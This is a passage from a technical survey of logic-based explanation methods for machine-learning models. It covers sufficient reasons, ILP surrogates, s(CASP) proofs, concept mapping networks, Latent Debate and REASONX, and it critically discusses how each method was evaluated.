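The solver can also handle larger forests. Izza and Marques-Silva proved that deciding whether a set of feature values is a sufficient reason for a forest is D^P-complete. This decision requires solving two hard problems, showing that the set is sufficient and showing that none of its members can be dropped. Using forests of 100 trees, they still computed a reason in under a second on average on 29 of 32 data sets. Their program was faster than Anchors on 96% of the instances. The forest in those experiments was the model being explained, so its reasons did not have to be transferred to another model.

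### Too many explanations

A list of 640,868 answers is of little use to someone who wants to know why a network did not classify an image as a 6. Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2022) concede in their companion paper, *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration*, that the number of counterfactuals quickly becomes unmanageable for a user.

Even a single decision tree can have this problem. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) report an MNIST image with 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons under one tree, and show two that differ in many pixels. They also prove that some shallow trees have many reasons for every instance. By their formula, a tree of depth 6 over 63 features can have more than 430,000 for each prediction.

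Decisions can have far fewer reasons when the data has fewer features. Ji and Darwiche computed all the sufficient reasons for decisions by random forests on 19 data sets, with trees of depth 4 at most. On 13 of these data sets, the average decision had fewer than seven reasons. The highest average was 761, on the data set with the most features (34). ASTERYX's forests had deeper trees and, on MNIST, used 784 pixels as features, so the choice of surrogate and features probably accounts for some of the excess.

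Ji and Darwiche did this without auxiliary variables, with a sorting network. They feed the trees' formulas into a grid of comparators, each of which replaces two formulas with their "or" and their "and". True results move to the front, so the fifth output is true exactly when at least five trees agree. Converting the result into a form that quickly gives all the reasons can be slow, and took over 50 minutes per class on one wine data set.

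Some reasons are redundant because features depend on each other. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant reasons. Neighbouring pixels in a pen stroke, for example, depend on each other, but a solver given only the forest's formula treats them as independent.

Showing the user just one reason is not a good solution. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a loan rule that accepts anyone over 20 who is borrowing for education, anyone with a credit score above 700 and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all three conditions but is told only about age and education cannot tell whether the credit score mattered, even though it would have been enough by itself.

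Audemard and colleagues suggest summarising the reasons with two lists: the features that appear in at least one reason, and those that appear in every reason. Both are quick to compute for a decision tree. In the voting example, the first list contains the fee freeze, El Salvador, the missile, and education spending. The second is empty because, by the duality, a feature that appears in every reason would be a counterfactual by itself, and no single vote changes the forest's prediction.

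ASTERYX gives scores to both explanations and features. An explanation scores higher if it is short, if it also explains many similar instances, or if the instance has few other explanations. A feature scores higher if it appears in a large share of the explanations, or if the explanations containing it are short on average. These are the feature scores for the voting example:

| Vote | Share of reasons | Share of counterfactuals | 1 / average length of its reasons |
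|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | 2/3 | 3/4 | 0.50 |
| Fee freeze | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| Education spending | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| MX missile | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.33 |

Three votes are equally important by their share of the reasons, but El Salvador comes first by the other two scores. Biradar and colleagues study similar scores, taken partly from the theory of voting power, and prove that each is the only one that satisfies a particular list of axioms. One counts the reasons that contain a feature, and another gives shorter reasons more weight. Choosing between the scores therefore means choosing between lists of axioms, and the reasons alone do not determine which list to choose.

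These scores have the same drawback as LIME's weights. A user who sees 0.50, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.33 cannot tell that "El Salvador and education" guarantees the prediction while "El Salvador and missile" does not. Showing a few short reasons next to the scores might be more useful.

### Agreement with SHAP

Boumazouza and colleagues compared their highest-scoring pixels with those from SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values from game theory. On around 100 images, the two methods agreed in 20% to 46% of cases. Looking at the images, they judged their own heat maps simpler and clearer, but they did not test this with users.

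Low agreement with SHAP is weak evidence against ASTERYX, because the two methods measure different things and SHAP has its own problems. Biradar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that SHAP can give a positive score to a feature that appears in no sufficient reason. High agreement would also have been weak evidence for ASTERYX, since the comparison doesn't check explanations against the network's behaviour.

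Neither ASTERYX nor the companion paper reports testing its explanations directly on the network, a gap that Marques-Silva also notes. Such tests would have been simple. One query is enough to check whether flipping a counterfactual's pixels changes the network's answer. To test a sufficient reason, one could keep its pixels fixed, vary the others many times and count how often the network gives the same answer.

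The forest's fidelity cannot replace that test, as the loan example showed. The risk may be greater for the digit surrogates, because each forest learned from only about 200 images, while a reason deduced from it covers all 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images. The counterfactuals are also risky, since a minimal change moves the image just across the forest's decision boundary and can fail on the network if that boundary is slightly misplaced. Boumazouza and colleagues could have compared the forest's reasons with the network's own, because these networks have two-valued weights and can be translated directly into clauses.

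## Learning logical theories over named concepts

ASTERYX explains a handwritten digit by listing pixels, because its formulas have one true-or-false variable for each pixel. A person would be more likely to say that the image shows an 8 because it has one loop on top of another. That explanation names parts and a relation between them, and it holds wherever the loops are in the image. Logic programs can express it because their rules contain variables that stand for any object:

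stack(S) :- contains(S, A), contains(S, B), on(B, A).

The sign ":-" means "if", so S is a stack if it contains some A and some B, and B is on A.

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns such rules from examples. Shakerin and Gupta (2018), in *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME*, define the task. Given background knowledge B, a set E⁺ of positive examples and a set E⁻ of negative ones, find a set of rules H such that:

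for every e in E⁺: B ∪ H ⊨ e

for every e in E⁻: B ∪ H ⊭ e

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". B and H must not contradict each other. For the stacks, B lists the blocks in each image and which block lies on which. If the black-box model f determines which images count as positive, H is a logic surrogate for f.

The explanation of a single prediction is then the proof that derives it, such as "this image is a stack because it contains b1 and b2, and b2 is on b1". If the rules contain no negation, the facts in the proof guarantee the conclusion whatever else is true of the image. They therefore include a sufficient reason for the surrogate's prediction, although some of them may be unnecessary.

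Aleph, a widely used ILP system, builds its rules one at a time. It picks a positive example and writes the longest rule that covers it, with every relevant fact about the example as a condition. It then looks for a shorter rule, made from some of the same conditions, that covers many positive examples and few negative ones. It removes the positive examples that this rule covers and starts again with one of the rest.

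### Swapping patches of an image

A heat map that highlights a green block and a blue block does not tell the user whether the classifier needs both blocks or needs the green one to lie on the blue one. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019) make this complaint in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, and combine LIME with Aleph to fix it. Their system, LIME-Aleph, takes five steps:

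1. LIME selects the k patches of the image that count most towards f's answer.
2. The system records each patch's colour and the relations between patches, such as "left of", "above" and "directly on".
3. For each relation, it swaps the two patches in the image and works out which relations now hold.
4. It queries f on the new image. If f's estimated probability for the class is at least 0.8, the image becomes a positive example, and otherwise a negative one.
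5. Aleph learns a rule from the examples.

The test images showed coloured squares on a red background, and f was a small neural network. In the first test, f classified images by whether a green square was to the left of a blue one, with 93.47% accuracy. From one image, LIME-Aleph made three positive and four negative examples. Aleph found a single rule that fitted all seven, which was that a green square is to the left of a blue one. For a second image, Aleph found a rule with a different form but the same meaning, again with 100% accuracy.

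In the second, harder test, a "tower" had a blue square at the bottom, with a green and a cyan square stacked on it in either order. The network reached 98.70% accuracy, but the rule that Aleph learned from 11 examples required only that the cyan square lie directly on something. That rule classified nine of the 11 correctly (81.82%). With one more patch, the rule became "cyan is above blue". Rabold and colleagues call these rules too general.

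The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 11 examples include at most four different images. Three patches form three pairs, so only three swaps are possible, and the system repeats a swap for every relation between the two patches. Swapping the top two squares leaves a tower. This swap occurs four times and, together with the original image, accounts for the five positive examples. The other two swaps move the blue square off the bottom and account for the six negative examples. The rule's two errors are probably the same image twice, with green at the bottom, cyan in the middle and blue on top.

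Rabold and colleagues had 1,000 test images for each network, but they report the rules' accuracy only on the examples used to learn them. This measures output fidelity on the training sample, which is tiny. No swap changes a square's colour or removes a square, so the examples cannot show what f would do if the green square were yellow. In real photographs, objects with irregular outlines are also hard to swap, as the paper acknowledges.

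### Rules with exceptions

Many useful rules have exceptions. Birds fly, but penguins are birds and do not. Shakerin and Gupta's algorithm, LIME-FOLD, learns a default rule first and its exceptions afterwards. In their example, Tweety and Et are birds that fly, while Polly, a penguin, and Kitty, a cat, do not. The algorithm starts from the rule that everything flies, and adds the condition with the highest information gain:

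t × [log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀))]

Here p₀ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples that the rule covers before the addition, p₁ and n₁ are the numbers afterwards, and t is the number of positive examples it covers both times. "Everything flies" covers two of each. Adding "is a bird" keeps both positive examples and leaves only Polly on the negative side, so the gain is 2 × (log₂ 2/3 − log₂ 1/2), or about 0.83. The conditions "is a cat" and "is a penguin" would lose both positive examples. No further condition gets rid of Polly, so the algorithm swaps the positive and negative examples and learns a rule for the exception:

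fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab0(X).

ab0(X) :- penguin(X).

The invented name "ab0" stands for an abnormality. "Not" means negation as failure, so "not ab0(X)" is true when the program cannot prove ab0(X). Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird and the program cannot prove that Tweety is a penguin.

Shakerin and Gupta used this method to explain XGBoost, a boosted-tree model. They ran LIME on each row of a data set, kept only the features that LIME listed for that row, and labelled the row with the model's prediction. LIME-FOLD then learned one program for all the rows, so the program is a global surrogate even though its features come from local explanations. One of the rules for heart disease is that chest pain of the asymptomatic type indicates disease unless the patient has no narrowed major vessels.

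They compared LIME-FOLD with Aleph on ten data sets, running Aleph both on the original data and on the features LIME had selected. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Data set | Aleph | Aleph on LIME's features | LIME-FOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Breast cancer | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| E. coli | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
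| Kidney | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Voting | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Autism | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Ionosphere | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Sonar | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Heart | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Wine | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

LIME-FOLD also produced the fewest clauses on eight of the ten data sets, all except breast cancer and wine. On the kidney data, Aleph scored higher with LIME's features but needed almost twice as many clauses. LIME's features did not raise Aleph's average, so the improvement probably comes mostly from learning defaults and exceptions. The comparison does not include a run of the new learner on the original data, which would have settled this.

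It is less clear what the scores show about XGBoost, because Shakerin and Gupta do not say whether F1 measures agreement with the model's predictions or with the true labels. If it is the latter, the table reports accuracy, which Craven and Shavlik distinguish from fidelity. Negation as failure causes another problem. A fact may be missing from the transformed data because it is false or because LIME did not list it, and the program treats both cases the same way. The statement "nothing shows that Tweety is a penguin" may therefore hold only because LIME did not list whether Tweety is a penguin.

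### Reading a proof

Someone who asks for an explanation also needs a readable version of the proof. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, get one from s(CASP), an interpreter that starts from a question and works backwards through a program's rules. It can print the successful proof as a tree in English. One of their examples describes Bob, who either goes to the opera or stays at home:

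opera(D) :- not home(D).

home(D) :- not opera(D).

home(monday).

When does Bob go to the opera? The answer from s(CASP) is any day D except Monday, with this justification (slightly reworded):

- Bob goes to the opera on day D, which is not Monday, because
  - Bob does not stay at home on day D, because
    - the first rule for staying at home fails, on the assumption that Bob goes to the opera on day D, and
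    - the second rule for staying at home fails, because D is not Monday.

The top line is the answer. It follows from the program's first rule, which requires the second line. To prove that Bob does not stay at home, s(CASP) has to show that both rules for staying at home fail, so there are two lines below. The last line is simple because the rule covers only Mondays.

The third line is circular. Bob goes to the opera because he is not at home, and he is not at home because he goes to the opera. s(CASP) accepts a circle like this if it passes through an even number of negations. The assumption that Bob goes to the opera is consistent with the rules, but so is the assumption that he stays at home on Tuesday as well. The proof therefore shows only that Bob may go to the opera on Tuesday. Shakerin and Gupta exclude such circles from the programs they learn, so a proof from LIME-FOLD should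 not depend on an assumption of this kind.

Arias and colleagues also applied s(CASP) to a program with almost 80 pages of rules for treating chronic heart failure. For one patient, the tree justifies a drug by the stage of the disease and a heart measurement of 0.35. It also shows that there is no evidence of pregnancy or of a history of angioedema (a kind of swelling), either of which would make the drug dangerous, so a doctor can check those absences too. Printing the trees made the program at most 15% slower.

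In that system, the program itself gives the advice, so the tree shows how the program arrived at it. Arias and colleagues mention programs learned by ILP as a future application. If such a program is a surrogate, its trees show only how the surrogate reached the prediction.

### Theories built from a network's activations

An explainer with access to f's internals can build a theory from them. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did this by training small classifiers called mapping networks. Each mapping network takes the activations of some of f's neurons and predicts whether the input shows a particular concept, such as a long train. The predicted concepts then go into an ontology, a formal set of definitions for a subject.

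Their images came from a data set of 500,000 artificial pictures of trains. *Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset* (2020) describes the data set and its ontology. In this ontology, a train is "Type B" if it is a passenger train or a long freight train. If f classifies a picture as Type B and the mapping networks detect "long train" and "freight train", a reasoner can derive f's answer from those two concepts. Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues report in their slides *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks* that all the justifications were correct in 85.5%, 94.2% and 90.6% of cases for the three networks they tested.

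This approach needs someone to write the ontology first. Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, learn the definitions instead. Fulde (2023), in a review with the same title, describes the design. The three networks each recognised one type of train with about 99% accuracy. The mapping networks had no hidden layers and learned from only 800 labelled images. For 3,000 further images, the outputs of f supplied the positive and negative examples, and the outputs of the mapping networks supplied the background facts. Concepts that a mapping network could not detect with at least 90% accuracy were left out of the background. An ILP system then looked for short definitions. Given 11 concepts, it most often found these:

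- Type A: a war train or an empty train.
- Type B: a long freight train, or a passenger train that is not empty.
- Type C: a mixed train or a rural train.

The definitions of types A and C are equivalent to those in the ontology. The definition of type B is slightly narrower than the ontology's, which includes every passenger train. Over 20 runs, the theories' output fidelity averaged 99.72%, 98.71% and 99.33%.

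Given five unsuitable concepts, the ILP system found nothing better for type A than the constant theory "every train is Type A", which matched the network on only 50.16% of images. For type B, the same five concepts produced "a train with at least three wagons, or a long freight train", which had a fidelity of 92.53% even though it does not mention passengers. The average fidelity over 20 random sets of five concepts was 72.6%.

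A learned theory's agreement with the known ontology is weak evidence about how the networks decide, because the ontology determined the labels and the networks reproduced about 99% of them. Anyone who knew the ontology could have written a theory with roughly that fidelity without examining the networks' activations.

In another experiment that addresses this problem, Ferreira and colleagues added four traffic signals to each image, two at the top and two at the bottom, and trained 50 networks to detect whether any signal was on. At least one top signal was on exactly when at least one bottom signal was, so a network could succeed by using either pair. With the data set's own labels as background facts, the ILP system always learned the theory that at least one bottom signal is on. With the mapping networks, it learned the bottom-signal theory for 42% of the networks, a top-signal theory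 for 22%, and other combinations for the remaining 36%.

The activations thus distinguished networks that behaved almost identically on the available images. To check whether the theories were right about each network, one could switch off only the bottom signals in an image and see whether the answer changes, but neither the slides nor Fulde's review reports such a check.

Fulde doubts that the method will work outside artificial images. Large models recognise too many concepts for people to label, and someone has to choose which neurons each mapping network reads. A more powerful mapping network could make up for a bad choice, but Fulde warns that it could also make f appear to perform computations that it does not. The slides describe an automatic search that partly addresses the choice of neurons. It reduced the mapping networks' inputs by 95% on average with similar accuracy, and in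 one case a mapping network needed only 4 of 10,480 activations to identify a war train. This makes it less likely that the mapping network did the recognising itself, but f may still ignore those four values when it makes its prediction.

### Latent Debate in language models

Mapping networks need labelled concepts. *Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) proposes a surrogate for language models that needs none, because it measures only how far each activation leans towards "True" or "False". The model receives a claim and has to classify it as one or the other. The method takes the model's internal state at each of the last five or six tokens of the prompt, in every layer except the last, and converts it into probabilities for the two words using the matrix that normally produces the model's output. Each state becomes a node with an initial strength τ between −1 (false) and 1 (true).

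Chen and colleagues call these nodes "arguments", in a metaphorical sense. Within each layer, every node influences the next one to its right. The last node of a layer also influences the last node of the layer above. If E is the sum of the strengths that reach a node, its final strength is

σ = tanh(E) + τ × (1 − tanh(|E|))

In the paper's small example, a node with an initial strength of −0.5 receives 0.1 and ends at −0.35. Another starts at 0.5, receives −0.35 and 0.6, and ends at 0.62. The sign of the top right node is the surrogate's decision. A user can look back through the graph to see which states supported or opposed that decision.

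Chen and colleagues measured agreement by counting how often the surrogate and the language model gave the same answer. They tested three fairly small open-weight models on 500 claims from each of six data sets. The table shows the average agreement, along with that of two simpler methods.

| Method | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all the nodes | 80.0% | 90.8% | 90.0% |
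| Latent Debate | 83.6% | 92.4% | 96.6% |
| Top right node alone | 87.0% | 97.2% | 95.4% |

On two of the three models, a single late state predicts the answer better than the whole debate does. Chen and colleagues concede that their method has no significant advantage in fidelity over simpler methods. They argue that a single node is still a poor surrogate, because it does not reflect the model's internal structure.

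The debate's structure differs from the model's, though. In a transformer, each state depends on the states of the current and earlier tokens in the layer below, whereas most of the surrogate's links run between tokens in the same layer. Chen and colleagues chose this simple graph partly because it matched the outputs better than denser ones. When each node influenced all later nodes in its layer and the same token's nodes in every higher layer, average agreement fell from 84.3% to 47.8%. Each node's strength also includes a weight for its token, based on how much the sentence's meaning changes without that token. These weights raised the average agreement for Llama-8B from 80.1% to 83.6%, but they come from a separate language model, not from Llama.

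The decoder also affects how each state is read. Chen and colleagues compared the direct conversion with a "tuned lens", which learns to predict the final output from earlier layers. On three data sets, the tuned lens raised agreement from 86.6% to 93.2%. But when they used the debate's features to detect false answers, the direct conversion had an AUC of 0.87 and the tuned lens only 0.67. A decoder that matches the final answer more closely can thus lose information from the middle layers that is useful for other purposes. Disagreement in those layers was the detector's strongest sign of a false answer.

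### Concepts a network contains and concepts it uses

Information can be present in a network's activations without affecting its output. Suppose the bank replaces its model with a network whose first layer copies five facts: late payment, low income, high debts, renting, and having a phone contract. The next layer multiplies them by 4, 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the phone contract has no effect on the output. A mapping network could still decode it perfectly. If late payers in the sample rarely have phone contracts, the ILP system might even learn that the bank refuses people without one, and this theory could have high output fidelity.

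An explainer can find this out by changing the value that represents the phone contract and running the rest of the network. Neither the refusal nor the approval changes. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, distinguishes this test from a weaker one, in which researchers change the *input* and see whether a neuron responds. The weaker test shows that the neuron detects the concept, but not that anything depends on the neuron. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the general procedure for the stronger test, which is to read the activations at one layer, change them (for instance by adding a vector), and pass the result to the next layer.

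*Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) shows how much the two tests can differ, using image classifiers and 50,000 photographs. Changing the single neuron most closely associated with a visual concept hardly affected the probability of the correct class. Changing many neurons together, along a vector learned for the concept, raised that probability by about 20%. Comparison changes had almost no effect, so the size of the change alone does not explain the increase.

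*On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2023), by two of the researchers behind the train experiments, proposes a way to alter what a network detects about a named concept, so that a user can see how the network behaves in a hypothetical situation. The same method could test a whole theory. If a network classifies trains as Type A because they are war trains or empty trains, removing "war train" from its activations should change the classification of a war train that carries a load, but not of one that also counts as empty. If the classification stays the same in both cases, the theory may be wrong, or the network may also represent the concept in neurons that the intervention missed.

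## Querying a surrogate with constraints and background knowledge

A refused loan applicant who needs at least €10,000 cannot use advice to borrow €5,000, and no applicant can become younger. The tool REASONX lets users include such conditions in their questions. *Declarative Reasoning on Explanations Using Constraint Logic Programming* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2023) illustrates this with an invented conversation. A 35-year-old learns that they were refused because their income is below €60,000 and they have an unpaid car lease. The smallest changes that would secure a loan of at least €10,000 are to pay off the lease or to be ten years older. The second option seems odd, so the applicant asks about people with the same profile who are 35 or younger. The model refuses all of them, which suggests that it may be biased by age. In the real tool, the user types these questions as constraints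 in Python.

### From tree paths to inequalities

REASONX works on a decision tree. It stores each path from the root to a leaf as a set of linear constraints, which are equations or inequalities such as a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ ≤ b. Consider an invented tree with four paths:

1. age ≤ 30 and income ≤ €40,000: refuse
2. age ≤ 30 and income > €40,000: approve
3. age > 30 and income ≤ €28,000: refuse
4. age > 30 and income > €28,000: approve

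Constraints can use numeric values directly, whereas a SAT encoding needs a true-or-false variable for every interval. A single constraint can also combine features, as in "income plus savings is below €50,000".

Constraint logic programming adds a solver for equations and inequalities to a logic program. While the program works through a query, it collects constraints in a store. If they contradict each other, it goes back and tries another path.

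To find the rule behind the decision for an applicant aged 29 who earns €25,000, REASONX adds the applicant's age and income to each path. Only path 1 is consistent with them, so the rule is that the tree refuses anyone aged 30 or under who earns at most €40,000.

To find a contrasting case, the user declares a second applicant whom the tree must approve and asks for the one nearest to the first. REASONX measures distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and adding the results. Suppose ages span 60 years and incomes span €200,000. Path 2 requires €15,000 more income, a distance of 0.075. Path 4 requires the applicant to be one year older and earn €3,000 more, a distance of 1/60 + 3,000/200,000, or about 0.032. The nearest contrasting case is therefore someone just over 30 who earns just over €28,000. There is no smallest number above 28,000, so REASONX replaces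 "more than 28,000" with "at least 28,000 + ε" for some tiny ε.

Adding the constraint that both applicants have the same age rules out path 4, and the answer becomes an income just over €40,000.

The user can also specify the first applicant only partly. If the user replaces "age = 29" with "age ≤ 30", the required income is still just over €40,000 for every age in that range. The tree's income threshold is thus €12,000 higher for younger applicants than for older ones. If the user instead leaves the income open, REASONX returns two answers for the 29-year-old, a refusal for incomes up to €40,000 and an approval for incomes above that.

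*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) ran similar queries on a real decision tree that predicted from census data whether a person earns over $50,000. It treated a prediction of lower earnings as a refused credit application. The applicant, who was 19 and had no capital gains, was refused under a rule that covered people with a capital gain of at most 5,119, an education level of at most 12.5 and an age of at most 30.5. A higher capital gain would reverse the refusal, either alone or together with a higher age. With the age fixed, only the higher capital gain remained, and the nearest contrasting case had a gain of 5,119.01. The answer was the same for an applicant aged "19 or younger".

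The path rule behind a decision can include conditions that a sufficient reason would drop. In the invented tree, for example, the applicant's income of €25,000 guarantees a refusal at any age. State and colleagues chose path rules because one instance can have many sufficient reasons, and a partly specified applicant may have none, since the prediction is still open. A user who suspects that age is irrelevant can ask REASONX for a contrasting case that differs only in age, and for this applicant it would find none.

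### Projection

An answer normally covers every feature of both applicants. Projection reduces it to the features the user cares about. If c(u, w) is a constraint on the features u and w, its projection onto w is:

there is a u such that c(u, w)

To remove a feature, the solver combines each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds. Suppose the 29-year-old's income can rise by at most €2,000 a year, so that it is at most 25,000 + 2,000 × (age − 29). On path 4 it must also be more than 28,000. Together, the two bounds give

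28,000 < 25,000 + 2,000 × (age − 29)

which means that the age must be over 30.5. On path 2, the same step requires an age over 36.5, which contradicts "age ≤ 30". Projected onto age, the full answer is "older than 30.5".

This answer means only that at any such age, *some* attainable income is enough for the loan. The tree still predicts refusal for an applicant who turns 31 and earns €25,000. A sufficient reason also leaves features out, but it holds whatever their values are.

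### When the tree stands in for another model

If the tree itself makes the decisions, REASONX's answers are true of the model, including negative answers. If REASONX finds no approved applicant aged 35 or younger with a certain profile, the tree approves no such applicant, unless the user has set REASONX to ignore low-confidence paths. Retraining can still make an answer out of date. State and colleagues trained two trees on separate halves of the census data, and the capital gain needed to reverse one person's prediction was 5,095.5 in one tree and 5,119 in the other. REASONX can search for contrasting cases that work for both trees.

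If the tree is a global surrogate, the answers are certain only for the tree. One query to f can test a contrasting case, but an answer that no such case exists is much harder to check, because it covers everyone who meets the user's conditions.

A local surrogate also limits the answers to its neighbourhood. In their experiments, State and colleagues built the neighbourhood by varying continuous features by up to one standard deviation and keeping all other features fixed. The tree therefore could not learn how changing jobs, for example, would affect the prediction for the applicant.

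The surrogates were trees of depth 3, fitted to XGBoost models on five data sets. "Answered" is the share of 100 instances for which the tree had at least one contrastive rule, which describes a region of contrasting cases.

| Data set | Global fidelity | Answered | Local fidelity | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 92.1% | 93% | 94.6% | 100% |
| South German Credit | 76.7% | 77% | 95.2% | 65% |
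| Give Me Some Credit | 98.3% | 99% | 87.4% | 100% |
| Credit card defaults | 92.1% | 92% | 99.4% | 96% |
| Australian Credit | 90.5% | 90% | 99.1% | 80% |

The global surrogates mostly failed to return an answer when their prediction for the instance differed from XGBoost's. The local surrogates on the German data had high output fidelity, but for 35% of the instances they gave no way to change the outcome. State and colleagues attribute this to neighbourhoods too narrow to reach the decision boundary. An applicant could easily mistake such a result for proof that no change would help.

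The choice of surrogate also affected a test for bias. State and colleagues asked how often changing only a person's sex could reverse a prediction about their income. For global surrogates of the same XGBoost model, the share was 6.9% at depth 3, 5.2% at depth 4 and 4.8% at depth 5, so the differences came from the surrogates. Changing each person's sex in the data and querying XGBoost directly would have been simpler.

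### Testing contrastive rules on the black box

REASONX can test a contrastive rule on f. It draws 10,000 points evenly from the region the rule describes and counts how often f gives the answer the rule predicts.

State and colleagues give an example from the census data, using a global surrogate with an output fidelity of 92.1%. XGBoost had predicted that a 41-year-old man earned over $50,000. According to the contrastive rule, a man with the same background, aged 41 to 90 and working any number of hours, would fall into the lower income class if his capital gain were at most 4,243.5 and his capital loss at most 1,805. XGBoost's predictions matched the rule on 99.82% of the sampled points. The nearest contrasting case had a fidelity of 100%, but this was measured on a single point.

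These numbers describe only one person. About three quarters of the people in the data set belong to the lower class, so it would help to know how often XGBoost predicts that class outside the region. Uniform sampling also ignores how features are related, so it may include many 90-year-olds who work 99 hours a week. REASONX gives no estimate unless the rule fixes every categorical or ordered feature and sets limits on the continuous ones. It also has nothing to sample when the tree yields no contrasting case.

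State and colleagues also compared REASONX with DiCE, a tool that generates counterfactual examples. With the depth-3 surrogate, REASONX's nearest contrasting case was 0.065 away on average, against 0.82 at best for DiCE. The comparison does not include a count of how many of REASONX's cases changed XGBoost's prediction, and some may have changed only the surrogate tree's.

In a comparison with Anchors at a threshold of 0.95, REASONX's rules had a precision of 0.979 and a coverage of 0.694, compared with 0.930 and 0.174 for Anchors. But REASONX returned a rule for only 70% of instances, while Anchors returned one for all of them. For the other 30%, the tree disagreed with XGBoost or had too little confidence, so leaving them out probably raised REASONX's averages.

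### Background knowledge in sufficient reasons

Some constraints describe what the user will accept, such as a minimum loan. Others describe which inputs can exist. Marques-Silva gives the example of an animal classifier, which should not have to consider elephants with wings. If K(z) means that the input z is possible, a set S of feature values is sufficient for g's prediction when:

for every input z: if K(z), and zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then g(z) = g(x)

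Adding constraints leaves the solver fewer inputs to check. Any set of feature values that was already sufficient for the prediction stays sufficient, and a smaller set may become sufficient too.

The bank's surrogate refuses late payers who have a low income or high debts. One sufficient reason for the refusal was "late payment and low income". If everyone with a low income has paid late, "low income" is a sufficient reason by itself. Such a constraint can also make counterfactuals require more changes. A clean payment record would otherwise be enough for an approval, but the constraint rules out low earners with clean records, so the applicant must raise their income as well. Marques-Silva reports that constraints learned from training data both shortened sufficient reasons and lengthened counterfactuals in experiments.

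A wrong constraint can make a false reason look valid. Suppose some people with low incomes do pay on time. The bank approves all of them, since they have at most 4 points, so "low income" is a false reason for both the surrogate and the bank. The solver still proves it, because the constraint has removed the applicants who would refute it. Adding a constraint can only hide counterexamples to a reason. If constraints contradict each other, no inputs are possible, and even the empty set counts as a sufficient reason. A REASONX query returns no answer in that case, which is easier to notice.

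Constraints learned from data need particular care. A sample with few low earners may contain none who paid on time, and a learner could infer the rule that low earners never pay on time. An explainer can look for real people who break the rule and query f on the inputs the rule excludes.

### Selecting rules by preference

Constraints may still leave many acceptable explanations. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (Takemura and Inoue, 2024) lets the user state preferences among them in answer set programming. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) describes how such programs usually work. Choice rules generate candidate solutions, and constraints discard the invalid ones. Weak constraints add penalties, and the solver looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty. In the paper's example, a manager can sell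 each donkey or make it a musician. A strict constraint allows at most one musician, and a weak constraint adds a penalty of 1 for each musician.

Takemura and Inoue take their candidate rules from the paths of a random forest or a boosted ensemble. To explain one prediction, they keep only the path that the instance follows in each tree, so an ensemble of 240 trees gives at most 240 candidates. They label every path with the ensemble's prediction, even if that tree predicted the other class. The solver then selects rules according to the user's preferences, such as high accuracy, wide coverage or few conditions.

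The choice of preference affects the rules' precision. Takemura and Inoue also extracted global rule sets from LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, and switched the preference from accuracy to precision. This raised the ratio of the rules' precision to the model's from 0.86 to 1.27 on census data, but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.60 on German credit data.

They compared their local rules with Anchors and with sufficient reasons from a SAT-based tool. In this test, precision is the share of covered instances for which the ensemble makes the same prediction as for the instance being explained. These are the averages for the census data:

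| Model | Method | Conditions | Precision | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Answer-set selection | 6.4 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Random forest | Anchors | 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 5.43 |
| Random forest | Sufficient reasons | 18.8 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| LightGBM | Answer-set selection | 4.9 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| LightGBM | Anchors | 93.6 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 27.92 |

Answer-set selection was the fastest method, but its rules were the least precise, with an average precision over all 14 data sets of 0.82 for random forests and 0.91 for LightGBM. This is expected because one tree's path does not determine how the other trees vote. A true sufficient reason should have a precision of exactly 1, so the 0.99 may be due to a small mismatch between the solver's formula and the forest.

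Anchors' rules for LightGBM were hard for most users to read or reuse because they had almost 94 conditions and covered 1% of people. The selected rules were short and covered 79% of people, but a rule that applies to most people explains little about any one of them.

The selection also measured accuracy against the true labels, so it could favour rules that describe the data better than they describe the ensemble. Takemura and Inoue suggest adding fidelity as a criterion for selecting global rule sets. This would also make sense for local rules, since the user wants to know why the ensemble made its prediction.

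## When a reason deduced from the surrogate holds for the model

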